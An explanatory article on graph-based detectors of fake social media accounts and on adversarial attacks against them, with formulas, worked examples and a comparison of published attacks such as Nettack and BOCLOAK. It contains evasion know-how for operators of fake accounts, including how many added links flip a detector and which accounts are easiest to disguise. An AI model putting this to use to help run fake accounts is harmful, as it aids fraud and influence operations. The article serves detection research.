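# Adversarial attacks on graph-based fake account detectors, and why realistic attack benchmarks are hard to build

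## How do graph-based detectors tell fake accounts from real ones?

Graph-based detectors classify the accounts of a social network as real or fake by examining the links between them, usually together with what each account publishes about itself. Most recent detectors are graph neural networks, machine learning models that classify each account partly by its neighbours. An adversarial attack on such a detector is a deliberate change to the social network, often no more than a few extra links, that makes the detector classify a fake account as real. Researchers run these attacks on recorded data to measure how much a detector can withstand, and they build benchmarks (fixed sets of data, attacks and scores) to compare detectors. These measurements are meaningful only if the attacks resemble something an operator of fake accounts could do, and judging that requires knowing what the detectors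 compute.

According to the survey *Graph-Based Fake Account Detection* (Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan, 2025), Facebook removed 1.3 billion fake accounts in 2021, and another 95 million were removed from Instagram and 20 million from Twitter (now X).

A fake account is one that states a false identity or falsely appears to be controlled by a human. Security researchers have long used the word Sybil for one of many fake accounts that a single operator runs. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) describes their purpose as gaining unfair power or resources for one malicious user. Most papers on graph neural networks instead discuss social bots, which are accounts that software runs wholly or in part. The two categories overlap, but a person can run many Sybils by hand, and a bot that openly identifies itself as a weather service is not a fake account.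 Strictly speaking, a detector trained on examples of bots detects automation, and its scores are useful for finding fake accounts only to the extent that automation and fakery occur together.

### From a platform to a graph

A graph-based detector represents a platform as a graph $G = (V, E)$, where $V$ is the set of accounts and $E$ is the set of links between them. On a platform such as X, links have a direction, so $(u, v)$ is in $E$ if account $u$ follows account $v$, even if $v$ does not follow back. On a platform built around friendships, both accounts must agree to a link, so links run both ways.

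Each account also has a feature vector, a list of numbers that describe it. Some features come from the profile (the name, the age of the account, whether it has a picture) and some from the content it posts. Others describe its place in the graph, such as its number of followers or its clustering coefficient, a measure of how many of its neighbours link to one another. Platforms have further evidence that outside researchers rarely obtain, such as IP addresses and the share of an account's friend requests that other users accepted. A minority of accounts are already known to be real or fake, and the detector has to label the rest.

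Links between fake and real accounts have a name of their own, attack edges. The proportion of links that join accounts of the same kind, real with real or fake with fake, is the homophily ratio:

$$\text{homophily}(G) = \frac{\text{number of links joining accounts of the same kind}}{\text{number of all links}}$$

### Trust that spreads from known accounts

The older graph-based detectors use only the links between accounts. One of the best known is SybilRank, which Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues described in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (2012) and deployed at Tuenti, then the largest social network in Spain, with 11 million users.

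SybilRank starts from a small set of accounts that staff have checked by hand and found to be real, the trust seeds. It divides a fixed amount of trust equally among the seeds and gives every other account none. Then it proceeds in rounds. In each round every account splits its trust evenly among its neighbours and takes up whatever its neighbours pass to it, so that the trust of account $v$ after round $i$ is

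$$T^{(i)}(v) = \sum_{(u,v) \in E} \frac{T^{(i-1)}(u)}{\deg(u)}$$

where $\deg(u)$ is the number of links that $u$ has. The total never changes. If the rounds go on long enough, every account ends up with trust in proportion to the number of its links, wherever the seeds were, and the result carries no information about who is fake. SybilRank therefore stops early, after a number of rounds proportional to $\log n$, with $n$ the number of accounts. By then trust has spread through the densely linked real part of the network, but only a little has crossed the attack edges into the fake part. The algorithm divides each account's trust by its number of links, so as not to favour popular accounts, and sorts the accounts by the result. Those at the bottom go to human inspectors.

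Cao and colleagues show the effect of stopping early in an example with five real and four fake accounts, joined by twelve links, one of them an attack edge. Two of the real accounts, the seeds, start with 324 units of trust each. After four rounds, the real account at the attack edge holds 30 units per link, and the other four real accounts hold between 44 and 48. The fake account at the other end of the attack edge holds 18 units per link, and the remaining fakes hold 5 or 6. After more than fifty rounds, all nine accounts hold 27 units per link. If the fake account farthest from the real ones gains one link to a real user who is not a seed, its trust per link after four rounds rises from 6 to 18, and the gap between the lowest real account and the highest fake one shrinks from 12 units to less than 7.

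Cao and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the attack edges fall at random and the real part of the network is well connected, the number of fakes that outrank real accounts is at most on the order of $\log n$ per attack edge. An operator therefore gains only by adding links to real users, not by registering more accounts. In a simulation, the researchers attached 5,000 fakes to a sample of 10,000 Facebook accounts. With 1,500 attack edges, a randomly chosen real account still outranked a randomly chosen fake one 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

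Nearly all of the 50,000 lowest-ranked accounts at Tuenti proved to be fake, as did about 90% of the lowest 200,000. By comparison, about 5% of the accounts that Tuenti's staff inspected because of user reports were fake. The ranking figures don't show how many fakes had befriended enough real users to rank higher, and Cao and colleagues concede that any detector that uses only links will rank such accounts as real.

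Other detectors spread suspicion as well as trust. Wang, Zhang and Gong (2018), in *SybilBlind*, set out the rule of one of them, SybilSCAR. Each account $u$ starts with a prior probability $q_u$ of being a Sybil: somewhat above 0.5 for known Sybils, somewhat below for known real users, exactly 0.5 for everyone else. In each round the estimate becomes

$$p_u^{(t)} = q_u + 2(w - 0.5) \sum_{v \in \Gamma(u)} \left(p_v^{(t-1)} - 0.5\right)$$

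where $\Gamma(u)$ is the set of $u$'s neighbours and $w$ is the probability that two linked accounts are of the same kind. With $w = 0.6$, a neighbour at 0.9 adds 0.08 to the estimate and a neighbour at 0.1 takes 0.08 away. An unlabelled account with three suspicious neighbours stands at 0.74; three further links to accounts that look real bring it back to 0.5. With $w = 0.5$ the links count for nothing.

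### Few attack edges, and homophily

Both methods rest on assumptions about how fake accounts connect. The first is that attack edges are few, because most people do not accept strangers as friends. The second is homophily, meaning that linked accounts tend to be of the same kind. Wang and colleagues treat the two assumptions as interchangeable as long as the fakes also link to one another, since if real and fake accounts each form a dense group with few links between the groups, most links join accounts of the same kind. They argue that operators have a reason to link their fakes together, because a fake account that only sends requests to strangers is often refused, and its few friends do not know one another, which makes it easy to catch by simpler methods.

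Their large Twitter dataset fits the assumptions well. Only 1.5% of its links are attack edges, which connect fake accounts to real ones, and 85% of its fake accounts belong to a single connected group. But the fit varies by network. On the Chinese network Renren, researchers found fake accounts embedded among real users.

Boshmaf (2016) tested a detector named Íntegro on Tuenti. Íntegro tries to predict which real users are likely to befriend fakes and gives less weight to those users' links. Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that were fake, was up to ten times SybilRank's. Precision cannot exceed 100%, so SybilRank's must have fallen to about 10% somewhere in that comparison. This test and the earlier deployment are not directly comparable, but the gap between 90% and 10% suggests that a trust-based ranking depends heavily on the links that fakes have at the time.

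### What a graph neural network computes

A graph neural network (GNN) keeps the idea of passing something along the links, but replaces the single number, trust or suspicion, with a whole vector, and the fixed rule with one that training adjusts. He, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Bot Detection via Heterophily-Aware Representation Learning and Prototype-Guided Cluster Discovery*, write layer $k$ of such a network in three steps:

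$$m_{ji} = M_k\left(h_j^{(k-1)},\; h_i^{(k-1)}\right) \quad \text{for each neighbour } j \text{ of } i$$

$$a_i = A_k\left(\{m_{ji} : j \in N(i)\}\right)$$

$$h_i^{(k)} = U_k\left(a_i,\; h_i^{(k-1)}\right)$$

Here $M_k$, $A_k$ and $U_k$ are the layer's message, aggregation and update functions, $h_i^{(k)}$ is the vector that represents account $i$ after layer $k$, and $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours. The initial vector $h_i^{(0)}$ holds the account's own features. Each layer computes a message from each neighbour's vector, pools the messages into one (by an average, a sum or a weighted sum), and merges the pooled message with the account's previous vector. After one layer an account's vector reflects its neighbours, and after two layers its neighbours' neighbours as well. A last step turns the final vector into a probability that the account is fake. Training adjusts the numbers inside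 the three functions until these probabilities match the labels of the known accounts.

Averaging over neighbours makes linked accounts look alike. This helps when accounts mostly link to others of their own kind (homophily), because a fake account with a plausible profile still picks up the traits of the fakes around it. Without homophily, averaging obscures the traits that would have exposed the fake account.

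### Following and being followed

An account chooses whom it follows but not who follows it, and a detector that ignores the difference throws evidence away. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *BotRGCN*, built a detector that keeps the two apart. For each account BotRGCN has one set of neighbours whom the account follows and another set who follow it. Each of its layers computes

$$x_i^{(l+1)} = \Theta_{self}\, x_i^{(l)} + \sum_{r \in R} \frac{1}{|N_r(i)|} \sum_{j \in N_r(i)} \Theta_r\, x_j^{(l)}$$

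where $R$ contains the two relations "following" and "follower", $N_r(i)$ is the set of neighbours under relation $r$, and each $\Theta$ is a matrix that training sets. The account's own vector, the average over the accounts it follows and the average over its followers each pass through a separate matrix before the layer adds them up.

A simplified example shows why this matters for attacks. Suppose every vector is a single number, 1 for an account that looks fake and 0 for one that looks real, and every matrix is 1. A fake account that follows four fakes and is followed by the same four scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If it then follows twelve real users and none follows back, the average over followed accounts drops to 0.25, the average over followers stays at 1, and the score is 2.25. The score falls to 1.5 only if all twelve follow back. If the detector combined both directions into a single average,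 the operator could lower that average without any real user following back. The trained matrices of a real detector are more complicated, but the operator still controls whom the fake account follows and still can't make real users follow it back.

BotRGCN builds each account's initial vector from four kinds of evidence: the profile description, the tweets, six counts, and eleven yes-or-no properties. RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, converts the description and the tweets into vectors, and the detector averages the tweet vectors. The counts are followers, accounts followed, likes, posts, active days, and characters in the screen name. The yes-or-no properties include whether the account is verified and whether it still has the default profile picture. Feng and colleagues removed each kind of evidence in turn and found that the yes-or-no properties contributed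 most. Two layers of message passing were enough.

The relational graph transformer, by many of the same researchers, goes a step further. BotRGCN gives every neighbour under one relation an equal say, whereas Feng, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneity-aware Twitter Bot Detection with Relational Graph Transformers*, started from the observation that a news outlet influences its neighbours more than an ordinary user does. Their detector computes the weight of neighbour $j$ for account $i$ by attention, the mechanism behind modern language models:

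$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{u \in N_r(i)} \exp(q_i \cdot k_u / \sqrt{d})}$$

The vectors $q_i$ and $k_j$, each of length $d$, are transformed versions of the two accounts' vectors. The weights under each relation add up to 1, so a few neighbours can make up most of the sum. The detector does this separately for "following" and "follower", then combines the two results with a second set of weights, one for each relation. It computes these by averaging over all accounts in the graph, so the relative weight of "follower" and "following" links is the same for every account.

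Feng and colleagues tested the design by removing or replacing parts of it. The transformer performed worse when they removed either kind of link. Accuracy fell from 86.6% to 84.4% when they replaced the attention layers with a plain graph convolutional network, the simplest common GNN, and to 85.1% when they replaced the learned weighting of relations with a simple average.

### Why detectors moved from features and text to graphs

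Early detectors fed hand-crafted features from profiles and posts to a standard classifier, and operators of fake accounts evaded them by changing those features. Researchers then turned to neural networks that process the text of tweets, which operators evaded by copying tweets from real users and mixing in a few malicious ones. The argument for graphs, according to Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan, is that a fake account has little control over its position among real accounts, because it can send friend requests but other users have to accept them.

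That argument is strong for friendships but only half true for follows, because an account's operator controls whom it follows as much as what its biography says.

Detectors that use graphs score higher than those that don't, but by less than one might expect from the argument. The relational graph transformer paper reports the following comparison on TwiBot-20, a public dataset of Twitter accounts. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the share of all bots that the detector finds.

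| Detector | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent neural network on tweets | 71.3% | 0.753 |
| Random forest on account metadata | 81.9% | 0.855 |
| Early graph convolutional network | 68.1% | 0.732 |
| BotRGCN | 84.6% | 0.871 |
| Relational graph transformer | 86.6% | 0.882 |

A random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees, beat the early graph convolutional network by a wide margin using only metadata. It also came within five points of the best graph detector. The graph alone is evidently not enough, and the successful detectors combine it with good features.

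On harder data, the advantage of graph-based detectors over feature-based ones grows in some comparisons and disappears in others. *TwiBot-22* (2022) introduced a larger Twitter dataset and reported that the feature-based detector SGBot fell from an F1 of 84.9 on TwiBot-20 to 36.6 on the new data, while the graph-based BotRGCN fell from 87.3 to 57.5. Qian, Zhao and Niu (2026), in *CSC*, trained separate classifiers on graph, profile, text and behavioural evidence and found that text was the strongest single source on TwiBot-22. Their best classifier without a graph (F1 59.0) scored slightly higher than their best graph classifier (58.0).

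Qian and colleagues also tested how well detectors hold up when bots' text looks human, since language models now write fluent posts at almost no cost. They replaced the text of selected bots with matching text by human users and left everything else unchanged. The text classifier's F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.68, and the share of bots it caught in the test fell from 100% to 60%. The graph classifier stayed stable, but the test changed no links, so it doesn't show how that classifier would handle an attack on the graph. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try one.

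### When fake accounts link to real ones

The simplest attack on the graph is to follow a lot of real people. Ye, He and colleagues (2023) call this heterophilous disguise in *HOFA* (heterophily is the opposite of homophily). For each bot in MGTAB, another public dataset, they computed the share of its neighbours that were also bots. That share was low for a large portion of the bots, and the lower it was, the less accurately a plain graph convolutional network classified them.

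The homophily ratio of a whole graph can hide this. He and colleagues report a ratio of 0.92 for MGTAB and 0.53 for TwiBot-20. Real users make up almost three quarters of the labelled accounts in MGTAB, and links among them can keep the ratio high however the bots connect. TwiBot-20's ratio is barely higher than the 0.51 or so that random links would give, based on its mix of labelled humans and bots.

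Detectors account for heterophily in two ways, one of which is to change the links between accounts. HOFA first trains a small neural network on account features, without the graph, and uses it to find the accounts most similar to each one. It then adds links between similar accounts, marked as a separate type to distinguish them from the original links. A bot that follows only real users therefore gains links to the bots it resembles.

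HOFA also changes the averaging. In ordinary attention, the weight of a neighbour lies between 0 and 1, so every neighbour pulls the account's vector towards its own. HOFA allows weights between −1 and 1. A negative weight pushes the two accounts' vectors apart, which is desirable when a link joins a fake account to a real one. An extra term in the training objective steers the weights towards the correct sign.

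BotHP, a system by He and colleagues that wraps around an existing detector, handles the problem differently. It runs a second, much simpler network alongside the GNN and weights the two results separately for each account. The second network processes only the account's own features, so its output stays the same no matter how many real users a bot follows. BotHP first trains without labels, partly by grouping accounts with similar vectors even when no path of links connects them. This is meant to catch members of one botnet that the operator has scattered across the network. Adding BotHP to the relational graph transformer raised accuracy from 86.5% to 87.7% on TwiBot-20 and from 89.8% to 91.5% on MGTAB.

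When He and colleagues removed the GNN, accuracy was still 85.6% on TwiBot-20 but dropped to 87.3% on MGTAB. So on TwiBot-20, where links are hardly better than random, detection depends almost entirely on the account's own features. This exposes a weakness in both HOFA and BotHP, which defend against false links by relying on the evidence that operators forge most easily. HOFA adds links based on feature similarity, and BotHP's second network uses only features. A fake account that copies a real user's profile and posts and also follows real users would challenge both methods at once. Neither the HOFA nor the BotHP experiments described here include an attacker who adapts in this way.

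### The vocabulary of attacks

In papers on attacks, the target account is the one whose classification the attacker wants to change, and the victim detector is the trained detector under attack. Edge editing adds or removes an existing account's links, as when a fake account starts following a hundred sports fans. Node injection adds new accounts and their links, such as a newly registered fake account that follows the target. An edge budget limits the number of links an attack may change.

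In an evasion attack, a fake account alters its links after the detector has been trained, until the detector classifies it as real. A poisoning attack tampers with the detector's training data. Wang and colleagues give an example that needs no technical skill. Platforms may hire crowd workers to label accounts, and an operator who signs up as a worker can label fakes as real. Fake accounts can also report real users as fake. The boundary between the two kinds of attack depends partly on how often the platform retrains its detector. If it retrains every month on the current graph, links used for evasion in May become part of the training data in June.

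In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the detector's design and parameters and can calculate which new link would lower a fake account's score the most. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows neither and must rely on outside evidence, such as which of its accounts the platform suspends. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), whose *RoBCTRL* attack trains groups of bots by trial and error, argue that only the black-box setting is realistic for social networks. They add that a black-box attacker cannot query the detector thousands of times, because unusual activity may lead to suspension.

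One way around this is for the attacker to train a surrogate model, a detector that stands in for the victim. An operator might train a copy of BotRGCN on a public dataset, find links that fool the copy, and use the same links against a platform whose detector is unknown, hoping they will fool that detector too.

Researchers usually measure an attack by its success rate, the share of correctly detected target accounts that the detector classifies as real after the attack. *My Brother Helps Me* (2023), a study of node injection against bot detectors, also measures the share of injected accounts that the detector flags as bots. An attack that hides one fake account by adding another that gets detected scores well on the first measure and badly on the second.

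## What do operators of fake accounts do in practice, and what is out of their reach?

An attack is a realistic test of a detector only if an operator of fake accounts could carry it out. The best evidence on what operators do comes from accounts that platforms have banned. Three studies measured how such accounts on Renren, Twitter and Facebook linked to real users. The studies cover only fakes that the platforms caught, so they probably miss the most careful operators.

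### Renren

Renren was a friendship network like Facebook and the largest social network in China, with 120 million users. The company gave Yang and colleagues access to its user data and server logs. The logs record friend requests as well as friendships, so the researchers could count refused requests. They also received data on the 667,723 Sybils that Renren had banned between 2008 and February 2011.

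A study of Renren compared 1,000 Sybils with 1,000 real users, after volunteers had checked every account by hand. On average, people accepted 79% of the friend requests that real users sent and 26% of those from Sybils. Sybils compensated by sending more requests, and a cut-off of 40 requests an hour caught about 70% of them and no real users. Their friends were seldom friends with one another. The average clustering coefficient, computed over an account's first 50 friends, was 0.0006 for Sybils and 0.0386 for real users. The Sybils' profiles were complete and plausible. Most showed photos of attractive young people, and 77% presented themselves as women, compared with 47% of all Renren users.

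A simple rule with one threshold each for acceptance rate, request rate and clustering caught 98.7% of the Sybils in this sample and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the real users. The acceptance and request rates come from logs that only the platform holds.

The banned Sybils on Renren had many links to real users and few to one another, the reverse of what the older detectors assume. About 80% of them had no link to any other Sybil (the paper's introduction says "over 70%"). The largest connected group contained 63,541 Sybils, with 134,941 links among themselves and 9.8 million links to real users (attack edges), or 73 attack edges for every internal link. Every other connected group also had more attack edges than internal links.

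Links between Sybils seem to have been accidental. Yang and colleagues took 1,000 Sybils from the largest group and sorted each one's friendships by date. An operator who wanted to make new accounts look established would link them to one another before approaching real users, but only a handful of the 1,000 fitted that pattern. In the rest, links to other Sybils appeared at random points in the account's life. The likely cause is the software that operators used. Three commercial programs for managing Sybils advertised that they searched the network for popular users to befriend. Successful Sybils have many friends, so the programs sometimes sent requests to them, and Sybils accept almost every request.

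The way Renren caught these accounts may have exaggerated how few links they had to one another. About 100,000 of the bans came from the researchers' own detector, which looks for accounts whose friends don't know one another and so would tend to miss a tight cluster of Sybils. But the other 560,000 or so came from Renren's earlier techniques, so this bias can't explain the whole finding. The pattern is also not universal, since Wang and colleagues describe the Sybils on Tuenti, where SybilRank did well, as densely connected.

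### Twitter

Gao, Gong and colleagues (2015) analysed a crawl of Twitter's follower network in *SybilFrame*. Because anyone can follow anyone on Twitter, they counted two accounts as linked only if each followed the other. This left 21.3 million accounts and 265 million links. They then looked up the status of every account and treated the 145,156 that Twitter had suspended as Sybils and the active ones as real.

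About half of the Sybils (fake accounts) on Twitter were like those on Renren and had no mutual link to another Sybil. Another 45% belonged to a single group of 65,579 accounts whose members followed one another. This group was denser than the network of real accounts, with 28 internal links per account compared with about 22.

There were 18.4 million attack edges, about 127 per Sybil, each linking a Sybil to a real user who follows it. But 16% of the Sybils had 90% of the attack edges, roughly 710 each, compared with 15 for each of the others. Around 90% of real users had no link to a Sybil, while 3% had 90% of the attack edges. Gao and colleagues suspect that this 3% consists of well-known accounts that follow back whoever follows them. A mutual link doesn't show who followed first, so some of these users may have followed the Sybil first.

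The labels are rough because Twitter suspends real people who break its rules and misses some fakes. Gao and colleagues inspected the 100 accounts their detector ranked most suspicious. Of the 29 that were still active, they judged 24 to be fake.

The choice to count only mutual follows also matters. Wang and colleagues used the same crawl and the same kind of label but counted a follow in either direction as a link, and found that most of the Sybils formed one connected group. Graph neural networks such as BotRGCN process follows in both directions, so their input graph is more like the one Wang and colleagues used. One-way follows among fakes are easy to create because they need nobody's consent.

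Refusals also distinguished Sybils from real users less well on Twitter than on Renren. Wang and colleagues ranked accounts by follow-back rate alone, the share of the accounts a user follows that follow back. The ranking had an AUC of 0.51. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen Sybil ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real user, and guessing gives 0.5. This may be because real users also follow many celebrities and news outlets that never follow them back.

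### Facebook

*Friend or Faux* (Breuer, Eilat and Weinsberg, 2020) studies new Facebook accounts that had passed registration checks but still had few friends. Its algorithm, SybilEdge, uses only whom a new account sends friend requests to and how those people respond.

Many of these fakes were rarely or never refused, and the refusal rate alone gave an AUC generally below 0.7, a much weaker signal than on Renren. Facebook's registration checks had probably already removed the crudest fakes.

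The identity of the people involved turned out to be more useful. About 65% of Facebook users were at least 1.5 times as likely to be picked by one kind of sender, fake or real, as by the other. Over a third were at least 1.5 times as likely to accept one kind as the other. SybilEdge learns these rates for each user from past requests and combines them by Bayes' rule:

$$p_i = \frac{\pi_i \prod_{j \in T_i} a_{ij}^S\, r_j^S}{\pi_i \prod_{j \in T_i} a_{ij}^S\, r_j^S + (1-\pi_i) \prod_{j \in T_i} a_{ij}^B\, r_j^B}$$

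Here $p_i$ is the probability that account $i$ is fake, $\pi_i$ is the estimate of that probability before any evidence, and $T_i$ is the set of people to whom $i$ has sent requests. The probability that a fake account picks person $j$ is $r_j^S$, and $a_{ij}^S$ is the probability that $j$ would respond to a fake account's request the way $j$ responded to $i$'s. The superscript $B$ marks the same probabilities for real accounts.

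Suppose that 5% of new accounts are fake, and that a new account sends a request to someone whom fakes pick twice as often as real users do. This person accepts 80% of requests from real users and 40% of those from fakes, so a refusal is three times as likely for a fake (60% against 20%). Together, the choice of target and a refusal raise the probability that the account is fake from 5% to 24%. A second refusal of the same kind raises it to 65%. If the person accepts, the probability stays at 5%, because a fake is twice as likely to pick this person but half as likely to be accepted.

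Breuer and colleagues trained SybilEdge on three months of Facebook friend requests and tested it on accounts that joined the following week. For accounts that had sent more than 15 requests, the AUC was 0.91. A version that used only the responses to requests reached 0.80, so an account's choice of targets helps considerably in identifying fakes.

Breuer and colleagues also discuss an adaptive operator who uses a sampling attack. The operator sends out some accounts as scouts, expecting to lose them, and learns which real users accept strangers. The remaining accounts approach only those users and gain many links to real people, which defeats a detector like SybilRank. SybilEdge is harder to fool this way, because a person who accepts everyone is equally likely to accept fakes and real users, so their answer drops out of the formula. A fake can still look more real by approaching people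 whom fakes usually leave alone. Breuer and colleagues can switch off the part of the algorithm that this exploits, but the algorithm then catches fewer fakes.

### Newer evidence from platforms

Meta (2026) reported that it took action against 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025, and estimated that fakes made up about 5% of Facebook's daily active users in that quarter. The number of accounts it acts against varies widely. In evidence to the UK Parliament, Meta gave a recent high of 1.4 billion a quarter and a low of 687 million.

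The count of fake accounts in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* excludes sign-ups that the company blocked, but it includes personal profiles that people made for a business or a pet. Meta detects many fakes within minutes of their creation, whereas a graph-based detector has to classify accounts that have survived long enough to form links. The count is therefore a poor guide to the accounts such a detector has to classify.

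Some operators now stockpile accounts. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 575,000 accounts that an operation in Pakistan had mass-produced. Most were dormant, and Meta believes the operation was probably storing them to use once they had aged. Meta also describes the wider trade as closer to a market than to a set of campaigns, with influence operations hiring freelancers and contractors in other countries. In such a market, the person who runs a fake account may not have created it.

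A hijacked account is worth more than an aged one because it comes with real friends and a history of real posts. Some people are trying to steal such accounts. When Meta took action against users who misused its AI models, the most common pattern was pressing the models to produce working attack tools, including phishing pages for stealing Facebook and Instagram passwords. These were attempts, so we can't tell from them how many accounts were stolen.

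Language models have changed what fake accounts post more than how they operate. Meta calls AI-generated content a near-standard component of many of the threats it tracks. One network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages used AI-generated posts as bait to find victims for gift-card fraud. A Pakistani influence network used AI to choose its targets, write in several languages and make realistic videos, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). As of August 2026, Meta had not seen operators extensively deploy botnets in which AI agents plan and adapt without a person in charge.

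Good content doesn't attract an audience by itself. In late 2025 Meta removed an Iranian network that had "creator" accounts, some posing as political scientists, and "amplifier" accounts that spread their messages. The network had not yet built a genuine following.

### What an operator controls

Operators control what their accounts' profiles say, what the accounts post, whom they follow and how they link to one another. On a friendship network, an account can only send a request, which the recipient must accept. Operators are also limited in how many requests they can send in a short time, because a burst is conspicuous, as the cut-off on Renren showed.

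Real users decide whether to follow back, but operators can influence them. At Renren's acceptance rate of 26%, a Sybil that wants 100 real friends has to send about 385 requests, leaving about 285 refusals in the platform's logs. An operator who knows which users follow everyone back can target them and get a much higher acceptance rate. An attack that adds follow-backs without accounting for the requests needed to get them is unrealistic, while one that allows no follow-backs is more restrictive than what operators face.

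An operator cannot change links between other people's accounts. A detector with two layers of message passing uses the links of the target's neighbours as well as the target's own. The operator can edit a neighbour's links only if they also control that neighbour, though they can choose which neighbours the target has.

Operators cannot make an account older than it is, but they can wait for it to age or use accounts that somebody registered earlier. The Pakistani stockpile suggests that this happens on a large scale. A well-prepared operator may therefore have accounts of many ages to choose from.

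Operators can influence but not fully control the platform's private signals, which include IP addresses, login devices and records of refused requests. Many accounts on one machine are easy to spot by their shared IP address, so operators spread them across machines. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that half of the hijacked computers under an attacker's control ran fewer than ten Sybils each. Spreading accounts out costs money, and operators can't tell how much the platform knows.

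*BOCLOAK* (Mukherjee, Alom and colleagues, 2026) includes most of these limits in the rules for its attack on bot detectors. The attacker may add follows from the target account but may not force a human to follow it, change the links between other accounts, or change anything about those accounts, including their age. For a newly created bot, the attacker may choose the name, biography and other features that don't depend on time. However, one step in the paper's overview of the method alters time-related features, which seems to conflict with these rules.

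### What an operator sees

Operators see what any user sees, and they also see which of their own accounts the platform suspends. They don't see the detector's scores, nor do they see its gradients, which a white-box attacker uses to work out which change would help most in evading detection.

A suspension is weak evidence of how a detector works. If a platform suspends 30 of an operator's 100 accounts, the cause could be their links, their text, a shared IP address or a user's report, and the platform doesn't tell the operator which. The other 70 accounts are no more informative, since the detector may have missed them or not examined them yet.

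Outsiders can still build a rough set of labels. Gao and colleagues did so by looking up which accounts in a Twitter crawl had been suspended, and in principle an operator could do the same and train a surrogate model on those labels. But Mukherjee and colleagues point out that, in practice, limits on automated access, computing cost and the risk of exposure rule out probing an entire social network.

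### What four published attacks assume

The table compares a real operator with the attackers in four published attacks. Nettack (2018), a general attack on graph neural networks, changes links and features around a target. *My Brother Helps Me* adds a single account next to the target. RoBCTRL trains groups of bots by trial and error, and BOCLOAK imitates the surroundings of bots that a detector already mistakes for humans.

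| Attacker | Can change | Knows | Gap between the attack and a real operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real operator | Own profiles, posts and follows; links among own accounts | Public pages; answers to own requests; which accounts get suspended | |
| Nettack | Links and features around the target, within a budget | The graph and its labels; uses a surrogate model | Can add a link to a real user without that user's consent |
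| *My Brother Helps Me* | One new account and its link to the target | Nothing about the victim detector | Small for the link, since the operator owns both accounts; the new account must also look new |
| RoBCTRL | Profiles and links of groups of bots | Nothing about the victim detector, and can't query it at length | Trial and error must take place on a surrogate, since failures on the platform cost accounts |
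| BOCLOAK | Follows of an existing or new bot, within a budget | The training graph and its labels; which accounts get suspended; no scores | Has the full training graph and its labels |

Nettack has the most serious gap for fake account detection. It was designed for graphs in general, so it treats a link as a table entry that can be changed without anyone's consent, even though a link on a social network can depend on a real person's decision.

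BOCLOAK is the closest of the four to the limits observed on platforms, but its attacker still knows more than an operator would. The training graph and its labels belong to the platform, and an operator has at best a partial crawl with suspensions as labels. BOCLOAK also chooses which bots to imitate partly by running a trained classifier and keeping the bots it classifies as human. Mukherjee and colleagues forbid queries to the victim detector, so an operator who followed their rules would have to use a surrogate classifier for this step or imitate accounts that have survived for a long time.

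## How do general attacks on graph neural networks work?

Researchers developed general attacks on graph neural networks mainly on citation networks, in which each node is a scientific paper, each link is a citation and each class is a research topic. Attacks on bot detectors borrow many of their methods from this work. The mathematics still applies when the nodes are accounts, but the assumptions about what an attacker can change often do not.

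### The attack as an optimisation problem

The standard statement comes from Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, the paper that introduced Nettack. Let $A$ be the adjacency matrix, a table in which the entry for two accounts is 1 if a link joins them and 0 if not, and let $X$ be the table of the accounts' features. The attacker replaces them with altered versions $A'$ and $X'$. For a target account $t$ that the detector correctly classifies as fake, the problem is

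$$\max_{A',\,X'} \; \ln Z_{t,\text{real}} - \ln Z_{t,\text{fake}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{u<v} |A_{uv} - A'_{uv}| + \sum_{u,i} |X_{ui} - X'_{ui}| \le \Delta$$

where $Z_{t,\text{real}}$ and $Z_{t,\text{fake}}$ are the probabilities that the detector assigns to the two classes after the change. If the detector is 80% sure that the target is fake, the objective stands at −1.39. Once it rises above zero, the detector classifies the target as real. The budget $\Delta$ limits how many links and features the attacker may change in total.

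Zügner and colleagues let the attacker control only certain nodes and require every changed link to touch one of them, a restriction that matters for fake accounts. The attacker controls the target itself in a direct attack, but only other accounts in an influencer attack, which changes the target's classification by altering its neighbours.

The probabilities $Z$ also depend on the detector's parameters, which stay fixed in an evasion attack. For a poisoning attack, an exact solution would require training a new detector for every graph the attacker considers.

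### A worked example

A very simple detector shows what added links do. Suppose that an account's score is the average of its own score, 0.6, and the mean score of its neighbours, and that a score of 0.5 or more means fake. The account's existing neighbours are fakes that score 0.9 each. The attacker adds links to real accounts that score 0.1 each. With $d$ existing neighbours and $k$ added ones, the score is

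$$s = \frac{1}{2}\left(0.6 + \frac{0.9d + 0.1k}{d + k}\right)$$

This falls below 0.5 when the mean over the neighbours falls below 0.4, which happens when $k$ exceeds $5d/3$.

| Existing neighbours | Score before the attack | Added links needed | Score one link short | Score after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.550 | 0.483 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 4 | 0.510 | 0.483 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 34 | 0.501 | 0.498 |

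All three accounts start with the same score, yet the third needs 17 times as many links as the first. Accounts with few links are the easiest to flip because each new neighbour makes up a larger share of their average. *Structack* (2021), a study of attacks that use only the graph's structure, likewise reports that attacks work better when they target nodes with few links.

At Renren's acceptance rate, the added links would take about 8 friend requests for the account with one neighbour and about 131 for the account with twenty.

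An attacker who can also remove links needs fewer changes. If an account with twenty fake neighbours drops nineteen of them and adds two real ones, its label flips after 21 changes instead of 34.

### Why discrete links make the problem hard

The example has only one kind of link to add, but in a real network every possible link has a different effect. A network of 10,000 accounts has almost 50 million possible links. Even an attacker who may change only five of the target's own links has about $8 \times 10^{17}$ combinations to choose from.

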